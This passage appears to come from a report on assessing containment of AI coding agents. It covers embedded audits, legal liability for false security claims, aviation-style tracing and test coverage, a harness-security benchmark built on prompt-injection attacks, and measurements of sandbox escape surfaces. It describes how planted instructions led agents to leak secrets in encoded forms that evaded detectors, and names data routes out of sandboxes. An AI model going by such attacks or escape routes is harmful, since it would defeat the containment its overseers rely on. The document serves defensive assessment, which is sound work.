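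Anthropic's arrangement gives broader access on paper, but in METR's first large report from inside the company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the preset categories it had announced. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

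METR worked under much worse terms for its earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR had far less secret material to disclose. Better access will often lead to more redaction, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of how open a company is.

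The publication rights allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet announced an embedded assessment of whether its sandboxes contain its agents. OpenAI's published plans mainly cover how models behave and whether monitoring would catch misbehavior. The nearest precedent is a smaller exercise at Anthropic in 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An embedded team with the same assignment and access to a research cluster could check most of the claims that matter to a buyer or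 regulator.

### Secrecy, cost and scarce expertise

Makers have fair reasons to limit assessors' access. A report on isolation may describe flaws that the maker has not yet fixed, and the source code of a runtime would help an attacker. Attackers also target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. OpenAI's answer is to have assessors work on site in a secure environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

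It is easier to protect a company's secrets when certifying isolation than in METR's study of research speed, because readers of that study can't judge its conclusion without the evidence that competitors want. Without printing any code, a report on Tarn can name the tested version, list the routes out of the sandbox, and state which attacks failed. If an attack succeeded, the assessor could publish that the claim had failed while withholding the technical details until the company had fixed the flaw.

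Withholding evidence even from officials is harder to defend. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report, and the company declined. In his letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but not for refusing a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

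Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to speak of "auditing" and "verifying" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies make few standard, falsifiable claims about it and there are no settled methods for measuring it. An auditor's verdict is then a private judgement, and she would rather see the evidence. Her argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a model has a hidden goal of escaping. It has less force for isolation, where a claim can be as definite as "this sandbox can't send data to an outside computer" and one successful connection refutes it. Tests of whether a sandbox can resist a very capable agent fall somewhere in between, since nobody knows how much a failed attempt proves.

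Assessments are expensive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort on the research-speed study at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, with around fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Transluce likewise takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but donors then bear the cost, and they are unlikely to fund assessments of every small company that sells a coding agent. A small company could instead build on a runtime that an assessor has already examined and pay only for a check of what it changed.

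Expertise may be the main limit on assessment. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, said that evaluators need skills suited to the system, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that testing a complete agent with its harness remains expensive. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to the people it assesses, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

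The criticism has force, because METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill, whereas a bank examiner has legal powers and does not need the bank's. But excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people who understand frontier models. The choice is easier for isolation, because penetration testers and virtualisation specialists work in a much larger industry and most have no connection to AI companies. A team could combine them with one or two people who know how agents behave, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits that need several kinds of expertise.

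### Legal risks of a false security claim

Courts and regulators can change a maker's incentives without any certificate. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, and the FTC does not have to prove intent. States have similar laws. California's allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large when thousands of customers have seen the same claim.

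The FTC has used this power against claims much like those about agent runtimes. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which only the participants can undo, while holding keys that could unlock meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to a security programme with regular outside assessments. It paid no fine, because the FTC usually can't impose one for a first violation of this kind, but breaking the resulting order can be expensive.

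Certifiers can also be liable. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual reviews of certified websites more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. An assessor that leaves its Tarn certificate in force without running the promised yearly tests would take a similar risk.

The False Claims Act applies to sales to the federal government. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to do so. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim, and a private person who brings the case, often a former employee, receives a share. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay.

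In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses while stating that its software met recognised standards. The Justice Department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. No court found Illumina liable.

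Suppose a tester told Tarn's maker in March that the package service relays data. If the company then used its old wording in an April bid for a federal contract, it would be in a much worse position than before the test. A certificate might help a maker show that it took care, but only if the maker had told the assessor what it knew. As under California's SB 53, a vague promise is safer for the maker than a precise one, but buyers can remove that advantage by requiring precise wording in the contract.

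Two official actions over the 2026 incidents could show how these laws apply to AI agents. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), reported the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has published much of what happened, but its account does not settle whether its safeguards fell below what the law requires, which was still an allegation in early December.

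The FTC's inquiry is at an earlier stage. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. By early December the FTC had announced no charges against either company.

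## Comparing documented controls with the implementation

An assessor who has access to a runtime's code, settings and logs can compare them with the maker's documents before attacking anything. The inspection has four steps:

1. List every documented control. The documents include the Security Target, the manual, sales pages, contracts and the system description in a SOC 2 report.
2. Find the code or setting that enforces each control, and read the setting's value on the running system.
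3. Find the test that exercises each control, and check that the test would fail if someone removed the control.
4. Work backwards from the runtime. List every service a sandbox can reach, every permitted destination, every credential and every setting, and find the document that accounts for each.

Steps 1 to 3 find controls that the maker promised but did not build, switch on or test, while working backwards finds undocumented code and routes. At step 2, an instruction in the model's prompt does not count as enforcement, because the model can ignore it.

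Aviation engineers have used a stricter form of this inspection for decades. Their standard, DO-178C, has good methods to borrow for agent runtimes, though it was designed to address mistakes rather than attacks.

### Severity levels and objectives in DO-178C

RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed the DO-178C standard in late 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to show that aircraft software meets the airworthiness rules. DO-178C sets objectives, describes activities that can meet them, and specifies the evidence a developer must keep. The FAA may ask for any of that evidence, including source code and test results.

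Before applying DO-178C, safety engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independent checking | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
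| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 | 18 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor: a slightly smaller margin, or an inconvenience such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more that require independence. Independence means that the person who checks a requirement or a piece of code can't be the person who wrote it, and the developer must document the separation. Both people can work for the same company, so this protects against an engineer's blind spots more than against pressure from managers.

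Matching scrutiny to the severity of a failure, as aviation does, would help with agent runtimes. A maker naturally spends the most effort on parts that look like security products, such as the firewall, and treats a package server as a convenience. Under the aviation approach, the package server would get the same level of scrutiny as the firewall if its failure could let an agent onto the internet.

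### Tracing in both directions

DO-178C requires traceability, meaning documented two-way links between each requirement and both the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The developer refines requirements for the whole system into high-level requirements for the software. Except at the lowest assurance levels, the developer then refines these into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly. Each low-level requirement is linked to its parent, its lines of code, and its tests and their results.

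Following the links forwards shows whether the developer implemented and tested everything required, and following them backwards shows whether every piece of code has a purpose. The developer has to remove or explain any function that nobody can trace to a requirement.

Engineers also add requirements that don't trace to a higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these "derived" requirements, and the developer must pass them to the safety engineers, who decide whether they create a new hazard. Similarly, a cache added to a runtime to speed up package downloads isn't in any customer document and seems harmless to the team that builds it, but it may have its own internet connection. A runtime maker could adopt this rule with little effort by telling whoever maintains the security claim about every new service that a sandbox can reach.

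Traceability cannot show that the original requirements were right. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and observed that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX largely did what its requirements specified, and those requirements allowed it to act on data from a single sensor.

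### Structural coverage, with an example

Structural coverage analysis measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, which a complete set of links does not show. The developer runs the tests written from the requirements and records which parts of the code they reach. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that aviation depends on coverage as one measure of when testing is complete, because nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality and nobody can test every possible input.

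Tests may never reach a piece of code for a few reasons. The developer may have forgotten a test or a requirement, and then adds it. The code may be a leftover with no purpose, which the developer removes. Or it may belong to a feature that is switched off in this configuration, in which case the developer has to show that nothing can switch it on by accident. Agent runtimes contain a lot of this disabled code, such as debugging tools and options for particular customers.

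Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision in the code, such as whether to allow a connection, to come out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose Tarn's firewall allows a connection only if the agent's session is active and the destination is either the harness or the package service. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

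| Test | Session active? | To the harness? | To the package service? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Allow |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the session is active, and the result changes, which shows that this condition affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the harness, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the package service. Decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 2, which produce both results without trying a forbidden destination.

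Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss a mistake. For example, a programmer might put the brackets in the wrong place, so that the firewall requires an active session for connections to the harness but not for connections to the package service. A sandbox whose session has ended could then reach the package service. All four tests would give the expected results and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. A fifth test, with an inactive session and the package service as the destination, would reveal the fault.

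The untested combination might never occur in service on an aircraft, but an attacker who controls a sandbox can try to produce it deliberately. Since a connection has only one destination, this decision has six possible combinations, and an assessor should test them all. MC/DC is more useful for larger decisions. Twenty independent conditions have more than a million combinations, but 21 tests are often enough to satisfy MC/DC.

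*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) cites an industry survey in which many aviation developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. A runtime maker could limit the cost by applying MC/DC only to the code that controls what may leave the sandbox.

### What transfers to a runtime

A network filter suits this method well because its rules are usually short, and an assessor can match each one to a permitted destination in the Security Target. A rule without a match either permits an undocumented route or is left over from an earlier version.

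The rules are often in a settings file that operators can change without touching the program. DO-178C calls such a file a "parameter data item" and requires the developer either to verify it together with the program or to test the program over the full range of values that the file may contain. If Tarn's customers can edit their own allowlists, the assessor therefore has to check how the firewall handles an empty list, a malformed entry and an entry that permits everything, as well as the default list.

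A virtual machine monitor, the program that runs each microVM, is harder to trace because it handles memory, processor state and emulated devices. The assessor can still usefully work backwards by listing the emulated devices and asking which requirement needs each one. Firecracker's designers limited the monitor to a handful of these devices, which leaves fewer parts to trace and attack.

The method is hard to apply to the software below the monitor, which nobody wrote from low-level requirements. The Linux kernel, for example, has tens of millions of lines of code and no such requirements to compare them with. An assessor of a container runtime has to either assume the kernel works correctly or rely on testing it with attacks. The language model is even harder to check this way, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights and no line of code implements "do not leave the sandbox".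 The inspection should therefore treat everything the model produces as untrusted input to the harness.

DO-178C's largest gap for this purpose is its view of failure. Hayhurst and colleagues described verification as a search for errors introduced during development. Unlike those errors, an attacker adapts to whatever the engineer has tested. Coverage also measures only the code that exists, so a missing check doesn't lower it. And a program can satisfy every functional requirement but still leak information through its response times.

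Aviation has separate standards for deliberate interference. DO-326 sets out a process for assessing security threats to an aircraft during its design, DO-356 describes methods for carrying out that process, and DO-355 covers security once the aircraft is in service. This division suggests a sensible order for assessing runtimes, in which tracing can first establish that the maker built what it described, and people with the expected attacker's skills can then test whether that is enough.

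### A trace table for Tarn

An assessor inspecting Tarn 3.4.1 against its rewritten claim and its manual might produce a table like this:

| Documented control | Enforcing code or setting | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall refuses direct connections to outside computers | A default rule on every host | Nightly attempts from a fresh sandbox | Traced in full |
| Access tokens expire when a session ends | None found | None found | Control missing |
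| New projects use the "isolated" network setting | The setting works, but the template for new projects selects "standard" | Passes, because the test selects "isolated" first | Control off by default |
| Sandboxed code cannot send data to outside computers | Firewall rules; the package service answers only from its own store | Covers the firewall and the package service | Route not covered: the name-lookup service passes unknown names to an outside server |

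These findings come from ordinary mistakes. A writer based the manual's description of token expiry on a design plan, but the engineers later postponed the feature. The company must now build the feature or correct the manual.

The network setting passes its test, so a dashboard of test results would not show the problem. The assessor found it by creating a project as a new customer would and reading the project's settings. Correcting the template will protect future projects, but the company also has to decide what to do about existing ones.

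The company had tested every route on its own list, but the assessor found the name-lookup route only by working backwards from the services that a sandbox can reach. Approved destinations need the same attention. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product, that could let data bypass the network allowlist through an approved server.

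### Ten mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this inspection on 40 coding harnesses in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, using material collected up to 31 August 2026. They had source code for 27 of the harnesses. The other 13 were closed products, for which they had only documentation and command-line materials.

The team first identified ten mechanisms that affect security:

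- Auto-approve lets the agent act without some or all of the usual confirmations. It removes a protection, unlike the other nine.
- Network isolation blocks connections by default or limits them to listed domains.
- Command allowlists specify which commands may run, or may run without approval.
- Command denylists block commands known to be dangerous.
- Tool permissions control access to outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software.
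- Prompt-injection filters mark, detect or clean hostile instructions in the material that an agent reads.
- Path restrictions limit which files the agent can read or change.
- Read-only modes prevent lasting changes.
- Audit logs record the agent's actions and the harness's decisions.
- Project trust settings determine whether the harness accepts instructions and settings supplied with a customer's code.

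Forty harnesses and ten mechanisms make 400 combinations, which Zhu and colleagues call cells. Two researchers and three language models rated every cell without seeing each other's ratings. They could rate a mechanism as always on, on by default but possible to disable, available only if the user enables it ("opt-in"), absent, or unknown. "Absent" required positive evidence that the harness lacked the mechanism. For every rating except "unknown", a model had to cite the lines that supported it, and a program checked that those lines existed.

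At least three of the five raters (two researchers and three models) agreed on 382 cells. The researchers settled the other 18 with a colleague. Agreement between the researchers was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.911, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha among the models was 0.669. Both figures exclude "unknown" ratings, so they don't measure how well the raters agreed on when the evidence was too thin to judge.

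The final ratings confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 cells and was absent in 83. The other 112 (28%) remained unresolved. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 were opt-in, 64 were on but could be disabled, and 32 were always on.

The opt-in share, about half, should be interpreted with care. Auto-approve is safer as an opt-in feature, and it was opt-in in 26 of the 30 harnesses that offered it. Read-only mode was opt-in in 30 of 31 cases, which is unsurprising because a coding agent that starts in read-only mode can't write code. Excluding these two mechanisms, 53 of 144 (37%) were opt-in, which still leaves customers a lot of protection to find and switch on. Tool permissions and audit logs were more often active by default, in 22 of 29 and 20 of 22 cases respectively.

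Raters could not resolve 69 of 130 cells (53.1%) for closed products, compared with 43 of 270 (15.9%) for products with available source code. They could not tell whether any of the 13 closed products filtered prompt injections. As with undocumented sandboxing, a mechanism marked unresolved may exist, but buyers can't check it.

The "open-source" group also includes Claude Code, although Anthropic had not released its source code for inspection. The team used an unofficial copy that someone had recovered from a published software package, and assessors of other products can't count on source code becoming available by accident.

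An assessor who finds a safety control in the code still has to determine how much it does. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and finds that their safety controls vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, had only limits on cost and number of steps. Codex combined policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and operating-system sandboxes on three platforms. The paper also reports that OpenHands, another of the eleven, can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside itself. An assessor of such a product has to trace two sets of controls and work out which applies to each action.

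### Security and usefulness in 2,500 trials

Zhu and colleagues next measured what happens when a user changes these settings in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They tested every mechanism except audit logs, which record actions without preventing them. All six used GLM-5.2, so differences between them did not come from the model.

The team wrote or adapted 23 programming tasks and placed misleading or malicious material in the files, tools and services that the agent would use. The agent could still complete each task properly without doing anything harmful. Each combination of task, harness and setting had ten trials, each in a new container. The 2,500 trials included 81,155 tool calls and took 589 hours of agent time.

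After each trial, programs checked whether the agent had done the requested work and whether the attack had achieved its intended effects, such as changing a protected file. They examined recorded events and the final state of the files, databases and servers, and ignored the agent's own account. The percentages below are shares of these checks, and a single trial could pass several checks of both types.

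| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Work checks passed, off → on | Attack effects found, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6 | 77.1% → 95.4% | 29.2% → 95.6% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Tool permissions | 6 | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 85.0% → 83.1% | 26.7% → 23.3% |
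| Path restriction | 4 | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| Project trust | 5 | 100.0% → 80.0% | 75.3% → 40.3% |

Auto-approve had the largest effect on security. It increased successful attacks in all six harnesses, but its effect on how much work they completed varied greatly. Qwen Code completed far more with auto-approve on, while Claude Code completed slightly less. With auto-approve off, a second language model judged the permission requests. A person might refuse more of them, or approve them all out of habit, so the results may not apply to human reviewers.

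Network isolation stopped nearly all the attack effects in the tested tasks, but the agents also completed considerably less of their work because both tasks required the network. Of the 162 work checks lost, 161 involved a network interaction, and the agents did about as well as before on code they could test locally. A customer whose agents don't need the internet could expect a much smaller loss. For other customers, a narrow allowlist or a store of approved packages might preserve most of the work, though each permitted route would need its own check.

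Agents with a command denylist passed more of the work checks, partly because the denylist blocked attacks that would otherwise have spoiled their reports. Security therefore doesn't always make an agent less useful. Project trust reduced the average amount of work completed, but the whole loss came from Gemini CLI, which wouldn't start in an untrusted project. The other four harnesses completed all their work, and attack effects fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

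The averages also hide large differences in protection between products. Path restriction reduced attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme. In Claude Code, attack effects stayed at 97.5%, and in Qwen Code they fell by only 2.5 percentage points. All four products have a path restriction, so they would score the same on a checklist. The protection from command allowlists varied similarly, partly because agents could sometimes perform a forbidden operation through an allowed command.

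The team changed one setting at a time, so a customer who combines several may get better protection than these results show. Each mechanism was tested on only two to four tasks, and another model might resist the misleading material better or worse than GLM-5.2 did. The six harnesses were among the best documented of the 40, because the team excluded any with more than one mechanism that was absent or unknown. The attacks relied on misleading an agent that was doing ordinary programming, so the trials do not measure how well a sandbox would contain an agent trying to escape.

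Zhu and colleagues recommend that makers publish, for each version, whether each mechanism exists, whether it is on by default, how users can change it, and which operations it covers. They also want harnesses to display the settings in force. These changes would let a buyer complete much of a trace table without special access.

### Settings that fail silently

A harness can fail to apply a correct settings file. GitHub lets large customers control their employees' use of its coding agent, Copilot, through one central file. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains that Copilot fetches the file when a user logs in, keeps it in memory and refreshes it every hour. Supported settings in the file override the user's own choices.

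On 25 September 2026 GitHub released a validator for this file. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". An administrator who mistyped a setting, or an auditor who inspected the file, could therefore see it saved in the right place and believe that the rule was active.

The validator finds errors in the file before they cause harm, but it can't show that the administrator chose the right policy or that each employee's copy of Copilot has loaded it. Convective, a consultancy that sells help with AI agents, recommends starting a fresh session after each change and checking which rules the agent has loaded. It also recommends writing a script that attempts forbidden actions and running it after every change. This is sound advice, because a refused action is direct evidence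 that the rule works on that machine.

A documented control may also not apply to every client. In July, GitHub (2026) extended the central settings to its Copilot app and cloud agent, and warned that any client the policy does not cover is a gap. An assessor who had checked the settings in a code editor earlier that month would not have learned whether they applied to employees using the app.

Defaults can be just as confusing. When GitHub (2026) introduced sandboxes for Copilot as a preview in June, users of the local version had to enable sandboxing within a session. GitHub (2025) had corrected a fault that sometimes gave organisations the wrong options for policies that their parent enterprise had left unconfigured. After the correction, such policies defaulted to "disabled", but GitHub did not change affected policies that were already enabled, to avoid disrupting customers. An assessor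 who tested a new organisation would have seen the safe default, while older organisations could still have the permissive setting.

The comparison should also cover what a runtime does when it cannot apply a control. Some tools run the agent without a sandbox if the operating system doesn't support one. According to Convective, the local sandbox that GitHub added to the Copilot app in September stops with an error instead. An assessor can test this by disabling the operating-system feature the sandbox depends on and checking that an agent will not run.

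### Formal proof and seL4

Formal verification can cover behaviour that testing and tracing leave unexamined, such as the combination that the four firewall tests missed. Engineers write the specification in a mathematical language and prove that the specification allows everything the program can do. A computer checks each step of the proof. Aviation also accepts this kind of evidence. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, among the documents that modify the core standard for particular techniques.

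The best-known example in isolation software is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that separates programs from each other. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, about nine of them spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. While working on it, the team found well over 100 defects in code that people had already tested and used.

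For the proof, the team assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware behaved as described, and that about 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code. Researchers also proved that a correctly configured seL4 prevents programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission. The proofs apply only to particular processors and configurations and do not rule out timing leaks.

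Large cloud companies now use similar methods. In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component of its newest servers that separates customers' virtual machines, and said it had used formal verification to prove the isolation. If outsiders can read the specification and its assumptions, such a proof could let users of a hosted runtime built on these servers rely on stated and checked properties of this component instead of having to trust it.

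The effort it took to verify seL4 is no longer a good guide to how much work a machine-checked proof requires, since AI systems can now write much of one. People still have to decide what to prove. For example, a proof that Tarn's virtual machines cannot read each other's memory would not cover the name-lookup route.

Tarn's company might get more from proving something smaller, such as the code that decides whether the firewall and package service may forward a request. That code is short, and its specification fits on a page. Existing tools can also analyse a cloud network's settings mathematically and find every path they permit between two points. Running such a tool on Tarn's network would show the path from the sandboxes to the name-lookup service and from there to the internet. It would not show whether the service passes data along that path, so an engineer would still have to test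 the service or read its code.

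## Testing the isolation that is actually deployed

An assessor who has traced Tarn's documented controls to code and settings knows what the company built. But the system's behaviour also depends on software the company did not write, such as the Linux kernel and the cloud provider's network. Some faults appear only in operation, such as a firewall rule that loads a second after the sandbox starts. A test runs the company's code and this other software together and records what happens.

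The tests work best in this order:

1. Reproduce the configuration that customers run.
2. Run harmless probes, which attempt things the runtime should refuse.
3. Measure the exposed surface, meaning the software and devices that code in a sandbox can reach.
4. Commission adversarial testing by people or AI agents who try to break out.
5. Check whether the maker's monitoring noticed.

The cheap steps come first because they can make the expensive ones pointless. If a one-second probe finds an open route to the internet, the company should close it before paying specialists for three weeks of attacks. The specialists then use measurements of the surface to decide where to look. The monitoring check comes last, but the assessor has to log the exact time of every probe and attack from the start to match them with alerts later.

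### Reproducing the customer's configuration

The assessor should obtain Tarn as a customer would, by opening an ordinary account, following the public instructions and changing nothing. An environment the company prepares for the test may have stricter settings or run a newer release. The assessor should also test some older projects, since a corrected default often applies only to new projects.

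Small differences in installation can reverse a result. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, examined Daytona, a sandbox product that starts its containers with a program called runc. They first assumed that users got runc from the Ubuntu operating system, whose maintainers had decided not to fix three serious flaws in that package. But Daytona's instructions tell users to install Docker, which includes its own repaired copy of runc. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore changed their verdict from "won't fix" to "current".

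### Probes that should fail

For Tarn, a first set of probes might look like this:

| Probe from a new sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Connect to the assessor's own server by its numerical address | Nothing arrives at the server |
| Look up a made-up name in a domain that the assessor controls | No query reaches the domain's name server |
| Ask the package service for a made-up package | The service answers "not found" and contacts nobody |
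| Leave a file on the package service and look for it from a second sandbox | The service refuses the file |
| Ask for a package that staff have approved | The package arrives |

The request for an approved package should succeed. If it fails too, the network may simply be down, and the other refusals prove nothing.

Each probe carries a random marker instead of real data, so a successful probe does no harm. The assessor should look for the marker at the receiving end, because in the name-lookup probe the sandbox may report an error even though the query containing the marker has already reached an outside server.

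A runtime can also probe itself. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a design for agents that separates the process running the model from the process that carries out its actions, with a working version called OpenParallax. At every launch, before the user or the model can do anything, the agent's process tries four forbidden actions:

- writing a file to the host machine
- reading a known file on the host
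- connecting to an unauthorised address
- reaching into the process that carries out actions.

If any of them succeeds, the program refuses to start. It logs the results in either case.

Start-up probes check the default configuration on every user's machine, which no outside assessor could do. But trying to reach a single unauthorised address does not test whether a package service can relay data, and start-up probes cannot detect that someone removed a firewall rule an hour later. The probes can also be faulty. An assessor can check them by opening the network on a spare copy and confirming that the program won't start.

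Every test also needs a detector, the program or person that decides whether a violation occurred. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, planted instructions that led an agent to add a secret to a report for an approved service. They fixed their detector before the runs so they could not adjust it to suit the results. It searched the delivered messages for the secret, including some encoded forms, and found five encoded disclosures. When they later decoded the saved messages independently, they found three more. Two of these came from runs protected only by a filter on the agent's requests, which raised the count of successful attacks against that filter from two in six to four in six.

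Keeping the messages made it possible to correct the count. An assessor should likewise keep everything that arrives, and beforehand plant known violations, disguised in several ways, to measure how many the detector catches.

### Five sandbox products on one machine

In the same study, Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured the exposed surface of five products that run code written by AI. They ran each product with its default settings on one rented server with a fixed version of Linux. The products use three classes of isolation: microVMs, a user-space kernel and containers.

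The comparison has six axes. Three rest mainly on tests of running sandboxes: how much of the kernel the sandboxed code can reach, what that code can learn about the host, and which further Linux protections an operator can add. The other three draw on public records of vulnerabilities, delays in applying patches, and fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of malformed inputs).

For the first axis, Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose 14 kernel features that attackers have used to take over a kernel or escape from a container. They checked from inside each sandbox whether a request reached the code behind each feature.

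| Product | Isolation | Kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Patching in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 2 | Current |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | Firecracker version unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted; unknown if E2B hosts it |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 11 | 10 | Current if installed as documented |
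| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | Cloud Hypervisor version unchanged for at least 471 days |

The counts out of 14 don't rank the products by how hard they are to escape, because a container shares the host's kernel and a microVM has its own. Arrakis's count is one higher than Daytona's, but that doesn't show that Arrakis is weaker.

Arrakis's count included an unexpected finding that code in the sandbox could open the device Linux uses to start further virtual machines. This exposes a large additional piece of kernel code to attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov sent the device three read-only queries and received genuine answers, but chose not to start a virtual machine.

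A small attack surface limits which code an attacker can reach, but that code may still have flaws. Firecracker's filter lets its process make only 55 different system calls to the host, the tightest limit in the comparison. Yet two Firecracker flaws that crossed the boundary between guest and host became public in 2026. Neither had led to a demonstrated takeover of the host. In the two years to May 2026, gVisor had no published flaw of this kind, and runc had four.

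Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to combine the axes into an overall score, because operators care about different things. Daytona's users, for example, received patches promptly, but Daytona starts containers in a privileged mode that prevents operators from adding several standard Linux protections.

### A verdict that depended on one thread

One of the Linux protections was the seccomp filter on system calls. A program can run many threads, or streams of instructions, side by side, and Linux can apply a different filter to each. The obvious check is to read the main thread's status.

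In earlier runs, Andronchik and Lokhmakov read only the main thread of Arrakis, which had no filter, and concluded that Arrakis left the filter for the operator to add. This made Arrakis look the same as microsandbox, where none of the 16 threads had a filter. When they read every thread in Arrakis, they found filters on 32 of 33 and changed the verdict to a pass. The filtered threads emulate devices for the guest, so they are the ones an attacker in the guest is most likely to reach.

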